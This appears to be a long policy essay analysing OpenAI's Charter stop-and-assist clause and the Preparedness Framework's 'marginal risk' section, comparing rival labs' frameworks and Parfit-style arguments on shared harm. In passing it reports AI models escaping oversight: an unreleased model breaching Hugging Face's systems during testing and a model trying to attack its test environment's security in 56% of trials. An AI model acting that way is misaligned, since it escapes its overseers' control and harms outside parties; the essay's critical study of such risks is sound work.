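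Altman denied that the provision existed when Amodei confronted him, and Amodei read it aloud. Altman told the reporters that he didn't remember this. The account isn't neutral, because it relies partly on the memory of Amodei, who left in 2020 to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Eighty percent seems too high, because a veto over mergers would not have kept OpenAI from stopping its own work or sharing its research. But a merger is the most complete form of help and the hardest to reverse, and Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to refuse one. The deal therefore gave Microsoft control over part of what OpenAI had promised, without changing the Charter's text.

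OpenAI still presented the clause as a working safeguard four years later. In a 2023 statement about its plans for AGI, it listed the clause, its cap on shareholders' returns and its nonprofit's control as arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. It did not explain how Microsoft's veto affected the clause.

### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI came closest to merging with a rival after its board fired Altman in November 2023. Reuters reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei turned down the job, and the companies did not merge.

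Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then a board member, later gave a somewhat different account in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He didn't know which side made contact first. He remembered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which he opposed. He said the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Nobody appears to have invoked the stop-and-assist clause, and the known reasons for the crisis had little to do with it. The *New Yorker* investigation, reproduced by Readwise, describes Sutskever's memos about Altman's conduct and directors who had concluded they could not trust Altman. They needed a new chief executive, and Amodei was an experienced candidate who knew the company.

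The clause would have been hard to apply in any case, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model available at the time and there was no public sign that Anthropic was likely to reach AGI within two years. The Charter's conditions were absent, even if a merger might have looked like the outcome it describes.

The episode does show how hard the clause would be to carry out. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned, and he did within days. A board that decided to stop competing would face employees with valuable shares and other job offers. If enough of them went to a third lab, many of OpenAI's researchers would still be competing after OpenAI had stopped.

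### Whether a rival has already met the condition

The 2026 essay *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argues that OpenAI should already have stopped competing. According to daily.dev's summary, its grounds are that Altman's predictions for AGI had shortened to roughly two years and that public rankings placed OpenAI's flagship models behind those of Anthropic and Google. The essay concludes that OpenAI technically meets its own condition for stopping, and treats this as a case of founding ideals giving way to economic incentives.

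If Altman thinks OpenAI will probably have AGI within two years, and a rival is ahead of OpenAI, he should think the rival will probably have it by then too. That is close to the sample trigger, so the inference is stronger than it may look.

The best reply is that public rankings don't show who is closest to AGI. They compare released models on particular tests, the order can change with each release, and a lab's strongest model may be unreleased. A narrow lead in a ranking is therefore poor evidence that a rival will reach AGI first, and the argument fails without better evidence.

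OpenAI could also reply that the rival is not value-aligned and safety-conscious. The essay's argument requires Anthropic or Google to be both, as well as ahead. Anthropic is the more natural candidate, since its chief executive once made the clause his first demand, but OpenAI could point out that Anthropic gave up some of its own unilateral commitments in February 2026. This reply is weaker than the first, because OpenAI can reject any candidate on such grounds and has published no standard that a rival could meet.

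OpenAI could also argue, correctly, that one lab's departure would not end a race with several others in it. But one departure could still help, because in the economic model discussed in the previous section, total risk rises as labs join. Dismissing the two-year condition as just an example would not be convincing either, because it is the only concrete test OpenAI has offered, and without it the company could interpret the clause however it wanted.

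The *New Yorker* reporters suggest an even earlier date, June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". They say this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing under the Charter. But Altman was writing about AI in general, and the clause applies only when a particular rival is careful and ahead. At most, his words suggest that the late stage described as a concern in the Charter had begun.

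Tech Trenches reports that Brockman ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". If he meant that OpenAI had already built AGI, the clause could no longer apply, because no rival could build AGI "before we do". The launch materials did not show that Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI.

When asked about AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", referring to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, not the Charter. Willison explains that under that deal, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The arrangement appeared to end on April 27, 2026. The Charter's stop-and-assist clause still depends on AGI, and if AGI is only a spiritual concept, nobody can estimate a rival's chance of building it within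 two years.

### Whether the promise still stands

The day before the Microsoft terms changed, Altman published five principles that some outlets took as a replacement for the Charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described him as rewriting the company's principles, and Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The new list does omit the clause, and in its June public policy agenda OpenAI (2026) says the five principles, beginning with democratization, guide its work.

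However, the Charter page still included the clause in full in August 2026, four months after the new principles appeared, and still introduced the Charter as describing the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission. The company therefore has two public lists of principles, only one of which includes the promise, and it has not explained how they fit together.

OpenAI also has an agreement with a regulator about the older list. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, listed the clause among six safeguards at stake and marked its future as unknown. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then secured commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to object to the restructuring. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the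 control of its nonprofit.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Delaware also requires publication, and its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the company's mission will include using the Charter's principles.

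These terms make it risky for OpenAI to remove the Charter quietly, but they don't clearly prevent changes to its wording. California's agreement refers to the Charter "as published at" OpenAI's web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever text is there at any given time. The agreement requires OpenAI to give notice of changes to its mission, but not of changes to the Charter.

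Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that OpenAI recommitted itself to the clause by adopting the Charter. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it also notes that the clause isn't in the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. So the promise seems to remain in place, but not in a form that a court could easily enforce.

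The restructuring also affects how OpenAI could carry out the promise. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The agreements don't specify whether a decision to stop competing counts as a safety issue, which the directors could decide even at great cost to investors, or as business strategy, where they could weigh that cost. A full merger would need the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must notify California at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, found that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board.

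Musk sued OpenAI over a different promise, that it would operate as a charity. He had left its board in February 2018, two months before the Charter came out.

OpenAI's recent statements fit poorly with the reasoning behind the clause, which makes most sense when there is one leading effort to support. In *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), the company said its cap on profits had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". In April 2026, Euronews reports, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. This is a serious objection to the clause, because pooling two leading labs' resources would concentrate power, which the Charter warns against.

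OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on November 30, 2026, says that competition, from a commercial perspective, drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also proposes shared safety standards, so it is not arguing for an unrestrained race. Supporting competition in general is consistent with wanting it to stop when AGI is close, as the Charter proposes, but OpenAI has not made that case recently. According to Tech Brew, insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behavior.

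In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose any information about how it would apply the clause. OpenAI does not appear to have published any, so a rival that believed it qualified would have no procedure for making that claim.

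## Clauses that let safeguards drop when a rival has none

OpenAI's Charter has no provision for a careless rival, but Section 4.3 of the company's Preparedness Framework, headed "Marginal risk", covers only that case. The clause dates from April 2025 and lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards, subject to three conditions.

### What has to happen first

OpenAI can use the clause only if another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, without putting in place safeguards comparable to "the ones we have committed to". OpenAI must also have been able to "rigorously confirm" all this.

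OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentioned only a developer that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework's own wording is broader and could cover a model that has never left a rival's lab. The broader wording makes some sense, because a powerful model can do damage before its release. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model, having underestimated what it could do. OpenAI disclosed that failure, but if a rival kept a similar one quiet, OpenAI would have nothing to confirm.

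Even after a model is released, outsiders can see only some of its safeguards. Anyone with an account can test what the model refuses to do, but it is much harder to tell how well the developer monitors users or protects the weights. Monitoring and weight protection don't matter once the weights are public, so OpenAI will find it easiest to show that a rival lacks safeguards when that rival develops open models.

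In cybersecurity, the trigger may already have occurred. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company first released a model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with almost no safeguards, roughly matched the best models of that month on AISI's short tests but not on long attacks, so OpenAI could reasonably decide either way on whether the trigger has occurred. OpenAI's account of preparing Astra for release mentions no adjustment for rivals.

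The comparison is odder at the Critical level, where the framework lists no safeguards for a rival to match. Until OpenAI specifies some, it has committed to "halt further development". A rival that kept developing a Critical model, even with good protections, might therefore fall short of that commitment, and OpenAI could cite this as grounds for easing its own halt.

The rival's system also doesn't have to be as dangerous as OpenAI's. Once the trigger occurs, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards "in that capability area", which covers both High and Critical models. Read literally, the clause could let OpenAI weaken its protection of a Critical model because a rival's High model is poorly protected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels, which he thinks helped people place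 models on a scale from no danger to critical. Now that only High and Critical remain, a model that barely reaches High gets the same label as one that is almost Critical, although they add very different amounts of risk.

### The three conditions

When the trigger has occurred, OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires. It doesn't have to, and it may do so only if it meets all three conditions.

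OpenAI must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The overall risk is the risk in the world as a whole, including the risk added by the rival. OpenAI makes this assessment itself and gives no figure for a meaningful increase.

OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. This constrains the company, because announcing weaker safeguards invites questions from customers, journalists and regulators. But OpenAI doesn't promise to give advance notice, name the rival, publish its assessment or say how far the safeguards have dropped.

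The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information to back up that claim. OpenAI states in the clause that the purpose is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Because OpenAI has to *keep* its safeguards above the rival's, the required level should rise if the rival's safeguards improve. The clause has no rule for when the rival withdraws its model, so it doesn't oblige OpenAI to return to its old standard in that case.

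The floor also works only if people can rank two sets of safeguards. Suppose a rival's model refuses more dangerous requests than OpenAI's, but the rival guards its weights less carefully. Which company is more protective depends on whether the main worry is a criminal misusing the model through an account or a foreign intelligence service stealing the weights. If the rival has no safeguards, as is nearly true of some open-weight models, OpenAI could meet the floor with almost any safeguards. Only its own assessment of overall risk would then limit how far it could lower them.

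### An example of the falling floor

In a hypothetical example, labs A and B each have safeguards that block 90% of attempted misuse, and both have a clause like OpenAI's. Lab C then releases an equally capable model with safeguards that block 40%.

The floor lets A fall to 41 but not to 39. This prevents undercutting, in which A drops to 35 to win back customers annoyed by refusals, C responds by dropping to 30, and so on. But B can also fall to 41, and then A and B are barely safer than C. If C, which has no such clause, later drops to 20, A and B may follow it to 21.

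Whether A can go that low depends on the condition about overall risk. Suppose 100 would-be attackers start at each lab, and stronger safeguards block everything that weaker ones block. B stays at 90. The table shows how many attackers succeed across all three labs, and how far A could fall if a "meaningful" increase meant anything above 5%.

| What attackers do when a lab blocks them | Successes with A at 90 | Successes with A at 41 | Lowest level open to A |
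|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 80 | 129 | 86 |
| Half give up, half try the other labs | 130 | about 155 | 77 |
| All try the other labs | 180 | 180 | 41 |

The condition's effect depends on *r*, the share of harm that rivals replace. If blocked attackers give up, *r* is low, A's safeguards prevent a lot of harm, and the condition lets A lower them very little. If they all move on to rivals, *r* is high, and anyone whom A blocks but C would let through succeeds at C. A's extra protection then prevents no harm, and only the floor limits how far A can lower its safeguards. The condition therefore lets OpenAI act on the replacement argument only where that argument is close to true.

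The condition has two weaknesses, though, both because it measures an increase against a total that rivals have already raised. If OpenAI interprets "meaningfully" as a proportion, A is allowed to add more harm when C does more. Before C's release, 20 attackers succeed in total if blocked attackers give up, so a 5% limit would let A add one more success. After C's release, the total is 80 and A may add four.

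The other weakness is that small increases add up. In the same case, A falls to 86 and the total rises to 84. B then measures its 5% against 84 and falls to just under 86, which takes the total to about 88. Each lab has stayed within the limit, but together they have raised the total by 10%, and either could repeat the process from the new figure. Each of Glover's bandits, who took a single bean from every bowl, could likewise say that his own contribution was small. The clause does not fix a starting point, but OpenAI could prevent this accumulation by measuring every later change against the risk at the time of the rival's release.

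### Harm that a rival's model does not replace

The example covers only misuse, where attackers can choose between models. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it also guarded against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The replacement argument hardly applies to that danger. If OpenAI's model breaks out of a test environment and attacks a company, a similar attack by a rival's model elsewhere would add to the total harm.

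OpenAI's tests suggest the danger is not remote. It gave models hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible, to see whether they would attack the security systems around the test instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Monitoring a model like Sol less closely would add to the risk, no matter how reckless other developers were.

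Section 4.3 doesn't separate the danger of a misaligned model from the danger of malicious users. It refers to the level of safeguards in a capability area, and in cybersecurity those safeguards include protections against both. An honest assessment of overall risk should leave almost no room to relax the protections against a misaligned model. OpenAI would have done better to exclude them from the clause, since a rival's carelessness is no reason to relax them.

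Protecting model weights is an intermediate case. Theft matters much less if an equally capable open model is already free to download. But if the best open model is even a few months behind, the thief still gains a real advantage.

### Earlier and parallel clauses

Anthropic had an escape clause a year and a half before OpenAI did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, covered an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped. If AI could help with the defense, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

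Anthropic's reasoning there is quite different from OpenAI's. It argued that the world might need its model to stop someone else who was already causing harm, not that the harm made its own restraint pointless. That condition is much harder to meet, because if a rival merely releases a poorly protected chatbot, releasing a second one would not stop the harm.

Anthropic made it easier to lower its safeguards in version 2.0, in October 2024, by adding a footnote that it kept through version 2.2. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own Required Safeguards on the grounds that it would add only a little to the risk. This is the futility form of the replacement argument. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including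 its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's clause followed six months later and is stricter in most respects. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has acted and keep its own safeguards above the rival's level. Anthropic's footnote set no minimum and would have let it lower its safeguards based on a forecast. But Anthropic's promise to press for regulation was the better idea. If a careless rival has made one lab's safeguards less useful, the remedy is to get the rival to improve, and OpenAI's clause contributes only publicity to that.

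Anthropic later claimed that its earlier policy did not depend on what other developers did. From October 2024 that was true of the main text, but the footnote already made an exception for cases where rivals were careless.

Google DeepMind has the broadest language. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presents its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and cautions that the company's adoption of them may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. It doesn't require any particular event to happen first, or commit Google DeepMind to confirm anything, announce a change or stay ahead of the weakest lab. Google DeepMind argues that the measures protect society only if all the relevant developers take them. This is more plausible for theft of model weights, where a thief can go to the least secure lab, than for a model's own misbehavior.

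Other developers' 2025 frameworks have no counterpart to section 4.3, but some define danger in ways that depend partly on what rivals' products can already do. Meta's strictest threshold applies to a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, and a model can hardly meet it if a competitor's product already enables that outcome. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond what is publicly available. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, states its main limits as scores for its own models, such as answering fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests, so a rival's release doesn't change them.

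| Framework | How rivals can affect safeguards | Conditions on lowering them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Restrictions may loosen in an extreme emergency | Consult governments; make a public case |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Required Safeguards may drop | Acknowledge overall risk; press for US regulation |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Adoption of the whole framework may depend on others | None stated |
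| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards may drop in one capability area | No meaningful rise in risk; public notice; stay above the rival |
| Meta (2025) | No clause, but the top threshold counts only what a model uniquely enables | None needed |
| Microsoft (2025) | No clause, but existing models count in judging added risk | None needed |
| Amazon (2025) | No clause, but public tools count in judging added risk | None needed |
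| xAI (2025) | Main limits are fixed scores for its own models | None needed |

A company without an explicit clause is not necessarily stricter. OpenAI has to announce when it lowers a safeguard under section 4.3, but a company that finds its model adds little to what is already on the market may conclude that the model never reached the threshold, and then it has nothing to announce.

### A way around the conditions

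OpenAI can reach a similar result without using section 4.3. Under the preceding section, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it already considers the baseline risk from other developers' models, judged partly by what is publicly known about their safeguards. If a careless rival has raised that baseline, the group could find more modest safeguards sufficient. OpenAI would not then be adjusting its requirements, so it would not have to acknowledge an adjustment or keep its safeguards above the rival's level.

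The framework's disclosure commitments are a partial remedy. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases, along with information about the safeguards for models beyond the High threshold. A careful reader might notice that a rival's model was a factor in the decision, but OpenAI may summarize or redact these disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, makes a broader criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that makes this more worrying. He thinks version 2 is structured more sensibly than its predecessor, and he welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and he concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If he is right, the standard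 is already so loose that OpenAI would seldom need permission to lower it.

### The criticism and OpenAI's reasons

The day after OpenAI published version 2, Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) carried criticism of the change from Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He saw the revision as part of an accelerating race to the bottom.

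OpenAI had used the same phrase in the clause to describe what it wanted to avoid. Both uses are reasonable because they refer to different kinds of race. Section 4.3 rules out competitive undercutting, where each lab sets weaker safeguards than the last, but it still allows careful labs to lower their safeguards to just above a careless lab's. In the example, A and B drop from 90 to 41 in this way if attackers can move freely between labs.

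*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the framework using affordances, a design research term for the actions that an object makes possible or difficult for its users. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving without preventing it. The paper examines whether the framework's provisions request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow particular actions. It also compares the risks the framework covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalog of dangers that researchers have attributed to AI.

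One analysis of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework finds that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, encourages OpenAI to deploy models with capabilities below the High threshold, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. Under the same method, section 4.3 would count as *allowing* weaker safeguards and *demanding* three things of OpenAI if it adopts them. Two of those demands depend heavily on OpenAI's own judgment, and outsiders could easily check only the public acknowledgement.

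The method is good at separating firm promises from statements that only sound firm. It is less useful for predicting what a company will do, because a company can do more than its policy guarantees, as OpenAI did when it added protections during Astra's delay. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities at first. This is some evidence against the most cynical reading of the framework, but one release shows little about what OpenAI would do if a careless rival were taking its customers.

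OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. For misuse, that argument is correct but incomplete. Safeguards also burden legitimate users, and OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes slow or stop defensive security work. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, keeping every restriction might hinder defenders without protecting anyone.

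OpenAI also has a commercial motive for dropping safeguards, which the clause does not mention. The new monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. A rival without such monitoring can charge less or answer faster. A company under that pressure will be tempted to conclude that dropping an expensive safeguard adds no meaningful risk, and the clause leaves that judgment to the company.

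### The 2026 rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, for reasons that had little to do with rivals. Axios reported that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching the thresholds it described. OpenAI wanted a new version to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI did not mention section 4.3, one of the newer parts.

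The revision is late by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra had reached that level and judged under the existing framework that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. By November 9, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a revised Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and a new tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework. Section 4.3 therefore still seems to be in effect.

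OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now limits what the company could do with the clause, because it bars the release of a model with unacceptable remaining risk whatever rivals do. The severe harms it considers start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. OpenAI could therefore meet all three conditions in section 4.3 and still be unable to release a model under the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, but it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and European Union laws, so regulators there have a reason to read it closely.

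The new version will probably have to define safeguards for Critical models, which would change how section 4.3 works even if OpenAI kept the section's wording. The measures for Astra could serve as a template. If the standard were published, outsiders could judge whether a rival's protections were comparable, and a rival that met it would no longer fall short merely for continuing development. This may soon matter in practice. At the August briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

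## Judging a model's risk against what rivals have already released

OpenAI may lower its safeguards under section 4.3 only if doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It therefore must work out how much of that risk depends on its own model, which is difficult when several models could each cause the same harm.

### Absolute, baseline and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the risk a model poses, assessed without regard to other developers' models. Baseline risk is the risk those other models already pose. Marginal risk is the risk that the model being assessed adds to the baseline.

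Let R(A) be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if lab A's model is the only one available, R(B) the chance if only lab B's is, and R(A, B) the chance if both are. For lab A:

absolute risk = R(A)
baseline risk = R(B)
marginal risk = R(A, B) − R(B)

If a rival has already released model B, the marginal risk of model A is the risk that A adds. This is easy to confuse with R(A) − R(B), the difference between the two models' absolute risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control. R(A) − R(B) is zero, but having both models could double the risk, so the second would add about one percentage point. A lab that finds its model no more dangerous than a rival's has therefore not shown that the model's marginal risk is low.

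A clause that depends on rivals' releases has to be based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, because a rival's release doesn't change the absolute risk of a lab's own model. The release raises the baseline risk, but this gives the lab a reason to relax its safeguards only if they now prevent less harm than they used to.

Developers do not agree on what to compare their models with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with most mature safety-critical industries, which check the risk left after mitigation against preset criteria and a stable baseline. An AI developer might compare its model with human performance, the technology of an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues consider using a competitor's model unusual. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a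 regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Comparing a new system's risk with an existing one's is common elsewhere and often sensible. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace, because organizations often can't measure the absolute risk of either. The replaced process goes away, but a rival's AI model usually stays on the market, so a new model can be just as safe as the rival's and still increase the total risk.

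### Comparisons built into frameworks and codes

OpenAI tracks a type of risk most closely only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those available in 2021. A harm therefore stays net new even if a rival releases a frontier model that enables it. The High threshold for biology and chemistry also compares a model's help with what 2021 tools offer, so a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's model any less likely to reach it.

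Under Section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group weighs the risk from other companies' models when it judges safeguards, so the baseline changes as rivals release new models. A model could stay at the High level for years while OpenAI accepted weaker and weaker protection for it. The framework doesn't specify how much the baseline counts, or whether a riskier baseline should justify weaker safeguards or stronger ones. A cautious group could reasonably decide that adding another dangerous model is less acceptable when many already exist.

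Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* originally tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would qualify. In April 2026, Meta announced a more rigorous version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which can be true of several models at once. Meta still compares each model with similar ones from other companies, but a model can now reach the highest threshold even if a substitute exists.

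According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind also narrowed the language of its safety framework in September 2025 by removing the statement that its adoption of the framework might depend on others. It may still lower security for a model that is not meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Under Appendix 2, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they can skip independent outside testing and the published summary of the model's risk report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must not create a materially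 different way for harm to occur, and it must not score higher than the reference model on relevant tests, except by a negligible margin or an amount that doesn't materially raise the risk.

Under this provision, a company can't justify its model's risks by comparing it to a reckless competitor's model, because the reference model must itself be safe. It must have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed a full risk assessment, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company also needs enough information about it to carry out that assessment, including access to the weights if another developer made it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the rules, describes a more typical use, in which a lab shows that its largest model is safe and then does much less work on two smaller ones with similar protections.

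Commitment 6 of the Code depends on rivals much more directly. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption makes sense when a thief could download a better model for free. But it applies whether or not the open model is safe, and it doesn't settle how to compare two models with different strengths.

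| Provision | What it compares the model with | What a careless rival's release can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "net new" test | Tools without frontier AI, such as those of 2021 | Nothing |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Dangerous models that others have deployed | Make weaker safeguards sufficient |
| Meta, 2025 | A world without this particular model | Keep the model below the top threshold |
| Meta, 2026 | Its own and outside models, as background | Inform the assessment |
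| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Lower the security it applies |
| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" | A reference model with acceptable risks | Nothing |
| EU Code, Commitment 6 | Any more capable open-weight model | Remove the duty to secure the weights |

### Two models and one catastrophe

Suppose labs A and B have each released a model without safeguards, and an attacker could do the same things with either one. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 2% if one or both models are available and zero if neither is.

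In a hypothetical market with two labs, A and B, the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year whether one or both of their models are available. Each lab correctly calculates that its own model adds no marginal risk, and can honestly report that withdrawing it alone would protect nobody. But if both labs withdrew their models, the risk would fall to zero. Over ten years, the two models together create about an 18% chance of catastrophe, and neither lab counts any of it in its marginal risk.

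The result also depends on when a lab does the calculation. Whichever of A and B releases first has a marginal risk of the full 2% on that day, and the other has a marginal risk of zero when it follows. Once both models are out, even the lab that went first can recalculate and find that its model no longer adds any risk.

### Parfit on harm that people do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter leaves the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. The group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented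 it by all acting differently. In the example of the two models, that group is A and B.

Parfit still accepted marginal reasoning in some cases. In another of his examples, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. If you credit yourself with a quarter of the hundred lives, standing on the platform looks better. Parfit thinks you should save the ten, because then 110 people survive instead of 100. This is a benign version of the replacement argument, and it also counts against dividing the 2% equally and telling each lab to act as if it caused 1%.

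The philosopher Ben Eggleston has objected that these two positions are inconsistent. In the mine case, Parfit cares only about the difference you make, but in the shooting case he condemns someone who makes no difference, just for taking part. One could reply that both verdicts favor the acts that would lead to the best result if everyone did their part. The rescuers do best when you leave, and the two labs do best when both withdraw.

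That reply doesn't settle what A should do if it knows that B will stay. Another philosopher, Frank Jackson, has argued that a group can act wrongly even though each member acts rightly, given what the others are doing. On his view, A and B together are at fault, but it doesn't follow that A should withdraw alone. The comparison with the shooting is also imperfect. A shooter gives up nothing worthwhile by not shooting, but if A withdrew, its customers would lose a useful product and the risk would still be 2%.

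Parfit's definition of the group also creates a problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. At least four of the mines would have had to protect him to prevent the disease. Five groups of four could have done this, so there is no single smallest group to hold responsible. The law in some places avoids this problem by holding every mine liable for failing to protect the worker, although no single mine's precautions would have saved him.

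Parfit's view is persuasive on responsibility, since a lab may still share responsibility for a harm when its marginal risk is zero. Jackson's view is the better guide to what a lab should do when its rival actually won't change its decision. But in the two-model example, each lab treats the other's release as fixed, although each could change its decision if the other did.

### Less perfect substitutes

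Real models are rarely perfect substitutes. Williams and colleagues write that when a lab lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's, misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold. The table shows how the example changes when these conditions fail or the models differ in other ways. The numbers are illustrative yearly risks in percent.

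| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Marginal risk of A | Marginal risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Some attackers can't switch | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Models more useful together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Separate dangers | 2 | 2 | about 4 | about 2 | about 2 |
| B more capable | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

When some attackers can't switch, the two marginal risks add up to 1.2, less than half of the total. When the models are more useful together, the marginal risks add up to 3, more than the total, because withdrawing either model would prevent most of the attacks. This could happen if one model were better at finding software flaws and the other at exploiting them. Judging a lab by its marginal risk can therefore make it look either more or less dangerous.

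Accidents and loss of control are separate dangers. Williams and colleagues argue that harm such as bad medical advice grows with the number of people exposed to a risky model, so a developer that drops its safeguards can still cause harm even if a competitor's are poor.

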